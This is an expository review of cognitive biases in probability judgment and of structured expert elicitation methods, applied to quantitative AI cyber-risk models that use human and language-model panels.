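Under the theory's unpacking principle, describing an event in more detail generally increases its support. Suppose an assessor's support is 1 for "a serious incident" and 9 for "no serious incident", so she puts the chance of an incident at 10%. If someone instead asks her about "a data leak, a large fraud or any other serious incident", the support might rise to 2, and her answer to about 18%. The list may remind her of possibilities she had overlooked, or make her give more weight to ones she already had in mind.

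Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 hospital physicians at Stanford, who read a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half got the same list plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The short list's "none of the above" covers the same illnesses as the long list's three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" combined, so the two totals should match. The physicians gave these illnesses 50% on the short list and 69% on the long one. They gave gastroenteritis 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

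In that test the answers had to add up to 100%, so lowering one meant raising another. A second test removed this constraint. Each of 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man admitted with a heart attack and judged the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in the hospital, die later within a year, live between one and ten years, or live longer than that. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to 164%. *Probabilistic reasoning and clinical decision-making* tested 84 residents and trained physicians on one case, and an individual doctor's probabilities for the competing diagnoses also usually added up to more than 100%.

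The excess disappears when there are only two outcomes. Medical students in Toronto gave the heart patient a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay, and a separate group gave him a 21% chance of dying during it, for a total of 99%. Support theory predicts this because both groups compared the same two descriptions.

*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) gives a rival account, in which people reason correctly from memories that they sometimes misread. If they misread each memory with probability d, their average estimate for an event with true probability P is (1 − 2d)P + d. With d at 5%, they would on average give an impossible event 5% and a certain one 95%. Average estimates for two complementary outcomes still add up to 100%, but those for four exclusive and exhaustive outcomes add up to 1 + 2d. Noise can therefore produce the pattern that support theory predicts. However, the Tel Aviv physicians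 would have had to misread about a third of their memories to reach 164%, so noise is probably not the whole explanation there. Adding more experts wouldn't remove the bias under this account either, because the noise pulls everyone's average toward 50%.

The noise account also predicts that the conjunction fallacy, judging "A and B" more likely than A alone, will be most common when A is unlikely and B is likely. Many AI scenarios join a rare step to several ordinary ones, so assessors who judge a whole chain at once could easily rate it more likely than its rarest step, even though a chain can't be more likely than any of its steps. The step-by-step method that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest prevents this error, as long as assessors multiply the probabilities of the steps and don't raise the product afterward because it looks too small.

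For a risk model, the unpacking principle implies that assessors tend to overestimate the probability of listed scenarios and underestimate that of missing ones. These errors push the total in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

The effect of splitting a scenario also depends on how the assessors combine their scenarios. Suppose they give one scenario a 6% chance, and splitting it in two would raise the total by 30%, as it did with the car. They would then have two scenarios at 3.9% each. A reactor analyst, who adds scenarios together, would report a total of 7.8%. The report card that Wisakanto and colleagues use shows only the highest-rated scenario, so its figure would fall to 3.9%. All of these numbers are in the same likelihood band, so the split would not change the band reported. An omission like the one in the car experiment, where the students were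 off by a factor of about three, often would.

### Anchors, newspapers and narrow ranges

The standard anchoring experiment, which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced in 1974, starts with an irrelevant number. Researchers might ask whether a person's chance of getting the flu is more or less than 90%, then ask for an estimate. A study that Slovic and colleagues review used true and relevant numbers instead. College students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 40 causes. The researchers told one group that about 50,000 people a year die in motor vehicle accidents and another that about 1,000 die from electrocution. The group given the smaller number made lower estimates for most causes, sometimes by a factor of five. Any worked example in an assessor's handbook could have the same effect, but leaving out the examples would make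 the scale harder to use.

People in these studies knew roughly which causes of death were common and which were rare, but they underestimated how much the frequencies differed. They estimated that botulism killed 183 people a year and heart disease about 24,000, while the recorded figures were 2 and 738,000. The recorded figures differ by a factor of 369,000, and the estimates by a factor of about 130. People particularly overestimated dramatic causes relative to other causes. For example, they thought homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes, when strokes killed about 11 times as many.

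People's errors matched newspaper coverage. Their estimates for the causes of death had a correlation of about 0.70 with the number of deaths reported in two newspapers, which rose to 0.89 and 0.85 when the researchers held the true frequency constant. Slovic and colleagues point out that the influence could run the other way, with newspapers printing what readers already care about. Either way, a hazard that gets a lot of press is likely to seem more probable than an equally common one that doesn't.

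People are also too sure of their estimates. They commonly express uncertainty about a failure rate by giving a lower and an upper bound that they believe have a 98% chance of containing the true value. In many experiments with different groups, the true value fell outside such bounds 20% to 50% of the time, instead of the expected 2%.

Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers did worse when they predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did. If their errors had been independent, seven calibrated engineers would all miss less than 1% of the time. But they were judging the same embankment, probably with similar methods, so this is closer to one large shared error than to seven separate ones. Risk assessors often put the same question to every expert on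 a panel, so those experts could share an error too.

The most extreme results come from an experiment in which 66 people picked the more common of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right. They were reasonably well calibrated up to odds of about 3 to 1. But they were right only 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to one or more. Participants in related studies believed their odds enough to bet on them. Most were eager to play a game that only an overconfident person would lose, and they lost sizeable amounts, which the researchers later gave back.

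### Very small probabilities

The scale Wisakanto and colleagues use runs down to one in a trillion, so it matters how people handle tiny numbers. People's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Slovic and colleagues report a 1980 experiment in which people judged how deadly various illnesses were. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people who catch influenza die of it, and their average answer was 393. The researchers told another group that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and asked how many die. The average answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000. The true rate was about 1 per 100,000.

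No form of the question gave the most accurate estimates throughout. For diabetes, the true rate was 800 deaths per 100,000 cases. Converted to that rate, the estimates were 487 from the group asked for the rate, 101 from the group asked how many people die, 52 from the group asked how many people survive for each one who dies, and 5,666 from the group asked for the number of survivors. The order of the illnesses was more consistent than the numbers, with cancer, strokes and heart attacks among the top four in every version.

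The Forecasting Research Institute has found a much larger effect with questions about catastrophe. In 2022 it ran a tournament on threats to humanity for specialists and superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have proved unusually accurate. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6% among specialists and 1% among superforecasters. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for extinction and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

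A follow-up survey asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" and showed them ten events for comparison, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate had dropped by a factor of 600,000, from likelihood band 7 to band 1 in Wisakanto and colleagues' scheme.

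Nobody knows which answer is closer to the truth. Asking for a percentage may keep people's answers between 1 and 99, while reading about lightning and presidents first may lead them to give odds in the millions. The follow-up changed the format and added these comparison events at the same time, so it can't show which change caused the difference in answers. A commenter on the announcement suggested giving the same rare events as percentages, which would separate the two effects.

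*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against comparing "1 in X" odds with different denominators, because some readers take 1 in 700 to be more likely than 1 in 500. For chances below 1%, it suggests expected frequencies, such as 5 in every 10,000 people. It also recommends giving a number in more than one format.

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* notes that in most situations people treat a very unlikely event as if it couldn't happen, but give it far too much weight once they are asked to think about it. Because a risk assessment requires people to think about unlikely events, they seem more likely to overweight the risks on its list than to dismiss them. They treat risks that aren't on the list as if they couldn't happen.

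### Whether specialists do better

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, so the results may not apply to professional risk assessors. However, some of the effects have been observed directly in professionals. Mechanics failed to notice missing branches, doctors gave higher probabilities to possibilities that were listed explicitly, and the geotechnical engineers set their bounds too narrow.

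The evidence on response formats is thinner. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes work with medical experts on a model of cancer of the esophagus. The experts marked several probabilities on a single line from 0 to 1, but they found the scale uncomfortable and seemed to space their marks for appearance. Asking them to imagine 100 patients was another option, but a chance of 1 in 1,000 would then be a tenth of a patient. A third method, choosing between lotteries, took too long for a model that needed several thousand numbers, and the experts found many of the lotteries hard to imagine. This was a working project with no control group, so it shows that specialists can have trouble with a format but doesn't measure how much the format changes their answers.

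The gap between answers given as percentages and answers given as odds has appeared only in the public survey. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most of the specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but another commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could matter. The arithmetic supports this: if specialists' estimates fell by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, a 3% risk would become about 1 in 33,000. The cause-of-death study likewise shows anchoring only in laypeople.

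A second objection is that the tasks were artificial. The doctors read a paragraph about a patient they couldn't examine, and they may have assumed that the researchers wouldn't ask about an outcome unless it was fairly likely. Redelmeier and colleagues gave three reasons why this assumption can't fully explain the results. The Tel Aviv physicians knew that their colleagues were judging other outcomes, and the two Toronto groups' estimates should have added up to more than 100% if being asked about an outcome were enough to raise its estimated probability. The effect has also appeared outside medicine, among people who knew that the researchers had chosen the possibility at random.

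The effect also changed decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the same case of fever and headache and asked whether they would order a CT scan of the head. When the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% ordered the scan, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four more serious conditions. However, none of these participants could look things up or argue with each other, as a team that works on an AI risk model for weeks can.

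Training helps somewhat. In a follow-up to the experiment on odds, the researchers gave 40 new participants a 20-minute lecture on probability, explained calibration and urged them to aim for it. The participants gave odds of 50 to 1 or more for about a third of their answers, whereas the earlier group had given odds above 50 to 1 for more than half. But only 83% of the new group's answers at 50 to 1 or more were right, when even odds of 50 to 1 call for 98%. The lecture made people give high odds less often, but it didn't make their answers at those odds much more accurate. The lecture was short, though, and *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* is more optimistic, describing gains in accuracy from selecting better forecasters, from psychological interventions and from response scales with finer divisions.

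To counter omissions, Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking broad categories into parts and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. An assessor who has described six ways an AI system could cause a blackout could spend the same effort describing how it might not cause one. This should reduce the bias toward whatever the assessor has spelled out, but only for possibilities that someone on the team can think of.

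Finer scales may also help with small probabilities. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, worked on a study of how much forecasters gain by giving precise numbers. He told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that they gained the most when describing very small probabilities, and gave the difference between 5% and 2% as one that matters for policy. Both are far larger than one in a million, so the finding doesn't show that anyone can tell one in a million from one in ten million. But it is evidence against very wide bands at the upper end of the scale, such as the one in which Wisakanto and colleagues put both 2% and 5%.

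## Expert panels tested against known answers

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting numerical estimates, with their uncertainty, from experts. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (Bedford, Quigley and Walls, 2006) concludes from psychological research that people don't give accurate probabilities when simply asked for them, which is why such procedures exist. To find out how much a procedure helps, researchers need questions whose answers they can check.

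### Cooke's classical model

In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues built that check into the elicitation, in a method they call the classical model. Experts answer the study's questions, which nobody can settle from data, along with about ten test questions from their field. The analysts know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. In one study of food poisoning, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the correct answer was 200.

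For each question an expert gives three numbers: a median, a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers mark off four bins. If the expert is calibrated, the true values should fall into the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, give the formula for how far the observed shares s depart from these expected shares p:

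I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

With n test questions, the calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get a value of 2nI at least as large as the one observed. Analysts look it up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. If the true answers to ten questions fall into an expert's four bins 1, 4, 5 and 0 times, her score is 0.68. A colleague whose counts are 3, 3, 2 and 2 scores 0.014, because half of the true answers fell outside his ranges, when only one in ten should. The chi-squared approximation is rough for so few questions, so analysts can use the score to detect only large differences between experts.

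An expert could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so the model adds an information score, which measures how concentrated the expert's distribution is compared with a flat distribution covering all the experts' answers. Doubling this score corresponds to roughly halving the width of the expert's 90% range. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff, which analysts usually set to maximize the combined panel's score. Calibration largely determines the weights because it varies much more than information. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies and found that the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

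The last step is to average the experts' whole distributions using these weights. Averaging the ends of their ranges is easier, but the result can be badly wrong. If one expert is nearly sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another that it lies between 10 and 11, the averaged range runs from 5 to 6, which both consider almost impossible. In the ground beef question, the average of the 48 medians was 533, while the medians of the combined distributions were close to 200.

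### Results from 49 panels

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) pooled 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, a threshold that only about one in twenty calibrated experts would fall below. They were professionals answering questions about their own subjects in carefully run studies, so a good question format is not enough to make most individuals calibrated.

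Combining the experts' judgments helped a great deal, even with equal weights. In Nane and Cooke's reanalysis of the same studies, equally weighted panels had a median calibration score of 0.29. That is below the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated assessor would average, but few of the panels failed the test, although most of their members did.

Testing whether performance weights improve on this is harder, because a method that picks experts for their answers to ten questions will naturally look good on those ten questions. Cooke and colleagues therefore computed the weights from 80% of each study's test questions, scored the result on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights had the better combined score (calibration times information) in 42 of the 49 studies. Their calibration was slightly worse, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, and the gain came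 from narrower ranges. Narrower ranges help an assessor choose between two safeguards when the equally weighted ranges overlap, but they are much less useful to an assessor whose main concern is overconfidence.

The data also support asking experts for ranges even when only a best guess is needed. Errors from averaging the experts' medians were typically 1.46 times as large as those from the median of their combined distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as those from the median with performance-based weights.

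Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts really are better than others or were just lucky. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times, which removes any lasting difference between people. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration score should fall in the top 5% of the shuffled scores in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimated that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

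### The case against weighting experts

Critics have asked since at least 2008 whether good scores persist beyond the test questions. The decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, recomputed the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 40 studies and found no significant difference.

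Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because it always shifts weight toward whoever was wrong about the removed question. Their example is convincing. One expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert seems four times as credible as the second, and the combined forecast for that tail falls to 32%. If a head is removed instead, the second expert gains the weight, and the forecast for that head also falls to 32%.

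The same example shows how much a single question can change the weights, which is also a problem in real panels. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues computed weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and seven of those eight had weights that ranged from zero to 100% depending on the set. The evidence therefore supports weighting experts more than it supports any particular set of weights.

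Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe raise a deeper objection, which *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) summarizes. Bolger and Rowe argue that the test questions mainly measure skill at expressing uncertainty. Someone who knows little but is aware of it could outscore an overconfident expert, and nothing guarantees that this advantage carries over to the questions the study is meant to answer. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that he sees no reason why it shouldn't carry over. The data can't settle this, because the quantities a study is meant to estimate are rarely observed. The held-out questions used for validation are still test questions, and advocates of the model did most of the validation.

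### Letting experts talk

The classical model needs no discussion between experts, and the Delphi method keeps their exchanges anonymous. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) lets them argue. Experts first research the question and answer it alone. They then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who tries to bring out differences in evidence and in how people read the question. Each expert then gives a second, private estimate, and the analyst combines these mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. Researchers have used the protocol for risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

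In the IDEA protocol, experts estimating a quantity answer four questions in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best estimate, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the two bounds. They give the bounds first so that they don't anchor on a best estimate and then add a little on each side. For the probability of a single event, they skip the fourth question, because a confidence level for a range of probabilities has no clear meaning when the event happens only once.

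*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues) reports a test of IDEA in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. About 150 people, from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts, answered questions such as whether Turkey would release an imprisoned rebel leader by a given date. Most of those who changed their estimates after discussion moved them toward the actual outcome. But no group estimated twice without a discussion in between, so reconsidering alone might have produced the improvement. Participants who commented and shared more sources had better scores, but this may only be because diligent people both contribute more and forecast better.

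Participants also narrowed their ranges after discussion, but Hanea and colleagues found no reliable link across participants between narrow ranges and accuracy. A group made up of the previous year's best forecasters did better than the others, and performance weights improved that group's forecasts slightly further, but neither difference was statistically significant.

According to Hanea and colleagues, the accuracy of Delphi panels often improves over successive rounds, but reviews have also found panels whose members converged without getting closer to the truth. Improvement seems to depend on experts seeing each other's reasons as well as their numbers, as they do in Wisakanto and colleagues' framework. Rae and Alexander add that groups are good at problems such as crossword clues, where the right answer is obvious once somebody says it. A correct risk estimate is harder to recognize,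 and someone who is confident but wrong can persuade the group.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

The case for using several experts is stronger than the case for any particular method of having them interact. Rae and Alexander cite a 1989 review by Clemen in which combining forecasts improved accuracy in every experiment and often beat the best individual. Averaging partly cancels errors when the estimates fall on both sides of the truth, but if they all fall on one side, the average is only as good as an expert picked at random.

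A little algebra shows the limit. Let each expert's error be B + eᵢ, where B is the shared error, the part they all have in common, and eᵢ is independent scatter with mean zero and standard deviation s. Averaging n experts leaves B untouched and divides the variance of the scatter by n:

mean squared error = B² + s²/n

For very small probabilities, it makes sense to measure errors in factors of ten, so B = 1 means the whole panel is too high by a factor of ten. The table uses B = s = 1. The last column shows how far the panel's highest estimate is expected to be above the experts' common mean, assuming normally distributed scatter.

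| Number of experts | Mean squared error of the average | Height of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.56 s |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.16 s |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.54 s |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.87 s |

Increasing a panel from one expert to ten removes nearly half of the squared error, but increasing it from ten to ten thousand would remove less than a tenth of what is left. No panel can reduce the squared error below 1.

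Researchers can use test questions to estimate how large the shared error is in practice. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) took 40 panels with at least ten members each, 698 experts in all, and recorded where the true value fell in each expert's distribution. The average correlation between experts was 0.39. If their errors are correlated to the same degree, even an infinitely large panel is equivalent to only about 2.6 independent experts (1/0.39). Cooke also found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

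On two of the ice sheet study's 16 test questions, according to Nane and Cooke's table, the true value was above all 20 experts' medians. If each median had an independent, even chance of being too high or too low, all 20 would err in the same direction on about one question in 500,000. Weighting the experts differently could not have raised the panel's median to the true value on those two questions, because the median of a weighted mixture always lies between the lowest and highest individual medians.

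Discussion might correct a shared error if one member knows something the rest don't, or spread one if the rest defer to someone who is wrong. In the IDEA tournament it apparently did neither, because the dependence between participants' answers was effectively the same before and after they talked. Analysts could instead model each expert's past errors and adjust the new answers for them. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) calls this promising but impossible without past answers to learn from.

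Wisakanto and colleagues' rule of keeping the highest well-reasoned estimate is a cruder protection. With five unbiased experts, the chance that all of them are too low is only 1 in 32, but the highest estimate is on average 1.16 s too high, a factor of about 14 when s = 1. The reported figure then happens to be nearly right if the whole panel is too low by a factor of ten, but is about 145 times the true one if the panel is too high by the same factor.

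The effect also grows with the size of the panel. A team of 20 would report a figure about five times that of a team of five with the same spread of opinion. The real effect is probably smaller, because discussion should narrow the spread before the rule applies and the requirement of good reasons removes some outliers. Still, a team that wants a margin of safety could report a high percentile of the combined distribution, which doesn't automatically rise with each new member.

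### Whether anyone is an expert on rare accidents

Rae and Alexander ask whether anyone can be considered an expert at estimating safety risk. They consider three advantages an expert could have: private information, an understanding of the causes, and a general talent for forecasting. Private information helps little with major accidents because there are too few past cases to learn from. The advantage can be small even for familiar risks. In one experiment, insurance underwriters, who regularly saw death rates in their work, judged them only slightly better than laypeople did.

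Understanding causes helps more, but only where the mechanism is well known and self-contained. Scientists can predict how a given amount of carbon dioxide will change the global temperature much better than they can predict how governments will react. In the power-grid scenario, engineers understand what replacing a damaged transformer involves, but nobody has comparable knowledge of who will decide to attack.

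Rae and Alexander accept that some people may have a talent for forecasting, but see no way to identify it except by past performance, and people who estimate the likelihood of rare accidents almost never find out whether they were right. Even the least demanding failure rates in the standards for safety-critical systems are too low for anyone to demonstrate. Rae and Alexander conclude that experts' risk estimates are "not fit for purpose when used as truth-engines". They recommend that experts describe the risk and give their reasons. Where numbers are unavoidable, they recommend a simple average, because they found no evidence that more elaborate ways of combining opinions do better.

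The best reply to the claim that nobody can identify skilled estimators is that test questions provide the missing record of performance. The shuffling experiment found lasting differences between specialists on questions from their own fields. Forecasting tournaments provide similar evidence. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) reports that small crowds chosen for past accuracy do better across different forecasting systems, and *An IRT forecasting model linking proper scoring rules to item response theory* used three years of data from one tournament to predict forecasters' scores in the fourth. This reply holds only for questions resembling the ones the estimators were tested on, and political forecasting is very different from judging whether an AI system will black out a region.

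For AI, much depends on finding test questions close to the target questions. Cooke and colleagues advise analysts to phrase each target question as an experiment that is possible in principle but impractical, then look for similar experiments that someone has already run but not published. Each step of the grid scenario offers possible test questions. For capability, experts could predict what share of an unpublished set of hacking tasks a new model will complete. For misuse, they could estimate how many attempts to bypass the model's safeguards will succeed in a planned exercise, or how many intrusions power companies will report next quarter. For harm, they could estimate how long engineers took to restore power after outages the experts haven't studied.

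Errors in small probabilities are easy to miss. If an expert gives each of 100 independent events a 1 in 1,000 chance when the true chance is 1 in 100, there is a 37% probability that none of them happens and the expert looks perfectly calibrated despite being wrong by a factor of ten. It is better to ask for a count out of a large number, as the ground beef question did. For example, asking how many of 100,000 automated attacks got through a filter can expose an expert's error about a rate of 1 in 10,000.

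The questions also have to specify the system. Bedford and colleagues note that risk analysts usually ask about precisely defined events, whereas the reliability of a product still being designed depends on decisions nobody has made yet. Developers keep making such decisions about AI systems after release, so a test question should specify a version and a date.

Even then, a panel could estimate each step well and still be wrong about the whole chain, for instance by overlooking that the attackers most able to misuse the model are also best able to keep the power off. The misuse step will probably remain the hardest to test, because intrusion reports cover people who tried and were noticed, while the estimate must also cover people who haven't tried because they never had a good enough tool.

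## Human and AI panels that supply numbers to AI risk models

Expert panels have begun to supply numbers for AI risk models, mostly models of cyberattacks. The most detailed work comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. Its researchers ran a small pilot on one step of an attack and then built nine complete risk models. They recruited a human panel for only one and used language models for the estimates in the rest.

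### A pilot on one step

In the pilot reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked security experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malicious software with a language model's help. They told the experts that professional forecasters in another study had put the chance without such help at 25%. To describe how capable the language model was, the researchers named the hardest puzzle it could solve in Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles. Each puzzle's difficulty is the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The experts considered five puzzles, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

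The researchers invited 20 experts, and 11 accepted. Two couldn't attend, and two more left halfway through the two-hour workshop. The remaining seven answered every question, but two had misread what was asked, so the researchers removed their answers. The estimates for the harder puzzles therefore come from five people, who had 15 minutes per puzzle to read, discuss and revise.

These experts put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the language models of early 2025, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The second range is wide largely because the organizers had split the experts into two groups, which reached different conclusions. One group reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that isolated puzzles have little to do with the messy work of a real attack.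 Members of each group mostly came to share its argument, so the panel's estimates were closer to two separate opinions than five.

The final answers for the easiest puzzle were all between 25.5% and 30%. Some experts explained that the attackers would already have the skills it required, which is a good reason to stay near the 25% they had been given. But anchoring on that number would produce the same answers. One expert's estimate fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion, perhaps because the expert had corrected a misreading or deferred to the group. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

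The pilot showed that the experts disagreed about whether success at puzzles predicts success in real attacks. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles won't settle this. They recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

### From a benchmark score to yearly damage

The full method has six steps, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out. Researchers choose scenarios, split each one into factors, and estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, which gives the baseline. They then choose benchmarks as indicators of AI capability, ask experts how each factor would change at each benchmark level, and combine the answers. For cyberattacks the total is:

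expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 50%, the expected damage rises about fivefold, to $250 million a year.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Besides Cybench, it used BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws from bug bounty programs, which pay people to report such flaws.

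The researchers asked a human panel about one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. The scenario has ten risk factors and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. The IDEA protocol requires four numbers for each estimate, so each expert had to give 400 numbers over two rounds, along with written reasons. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part.

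For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from an AI panel, a group of language-model instances that replaces human experts. Five instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 each received a description of a different security expert to imitate. They made one round of estimates because a second round hadn't noticeably improved the results in early trials. One human expert then checked all their figures for implausible values. Human experts also reviewed the baselines, one expert per model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer given a finished model may anchor on its numbers.

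A computer simulation combines the estimates. It picks one panelist at random, draws a value for each factor from the ranges that panelist gave, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. Using one panelist at a time keeps a pessimist's high estimates together, so the spread of the results reflects disagreement within the panel. The spread can be reassuringly narrow even if every panelist's estimates are too high, because it doesn't reflect errors they share.

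The researchers built some judgments into the models before any panel met. They favored types of attack that were already common, and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a real difference. A language model ranked the BountyBench tasks by difficulty, and a human expert checked part of the ranking. The researchers found no suitable benchmark for the ability to deceive people, so they used the technical benchmarks to estimate that too.

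### Results of the nine models

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in October 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline. The researchers had left out scenarios where they expected no effect, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Expected damage rose most for amateur phishing. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI system that could solve all the benchmark tasks.

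Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The AI panelists argued that current tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The AI panelists often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as damage, the simulation uses a distribution with this mean:

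mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage has a best guess of $10 million and a range from $5 million to $100 million, which gives a mean of about $24 million. A panelist who thinks AI makes attacks slightly worse might give a best guess of $12 million and a range from $8 million to $16 million, which gives a mean of $12 million. In the model, AI therefore appears to halve the damage, even though the panelist's best guess is 20% higher than the baseline's.

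The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, which would mean that AI hinders the attackers. This expert may have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

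The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people might if they took disagreement as a sign that they could be wrong. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.80 across experts. A low correlation doesn't prove overconfidence, because the outlier may be right.

An AI panel also answered the questions about small businesses. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but its quantities were as much as 70% lower. The totals differed much more, and the human panel's estimated increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the AI panel's. Differences compound when quantities are multiplied, so if three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is about 1/37 as large.

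Murray and colleagues describe the results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't adapt, which probably makes the totals too high. They may also miss rare, extreme losses, which would make the totals too low. The method doesn't cover entirely new kinds of attack, which the researchers call unknown unknowns. The case for publishing the numbers anyway is that critics can identify which estimate they dispute, which is hard to do with a risk rated "moderate".

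### How errors multiply

If a total is the product of ten factors and each is 30% too high, the total is too high by a factor of 1.3¹⁰, or about 14. If each factor is instead equally likely to be too high or too low by that same ratio, independently of the others, the errors partly cancel and the total is typically off by a factor of about 2.3.

The second figure comes from working with logarithms, because the logarithms of multiplied errors add up. The sum of ten independent errors is typically √10 times as large as one of them, and e raised to the power √10 × ln 1.3 is about 2.3. Real errors may lie between the two cases. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two factors, measured on this logarithmic scale, then:

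typical error in the total = exp(ln 1.3 × √(10 + 90ρ))

| Average correlation between errors | Typical error in the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | Factor of 2.3 |
| 0.1 | Factor of 3.1 |
| 0.3 | Factor of 4.9 |
| 0.5 | Factor of 7.0 |
| 1 | Factor of 14 |

Ignoring even modest correlations between factors can cause a large error in a model's result, because ten factors form 45 pairs. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that modelers can rarely justify this assumption.

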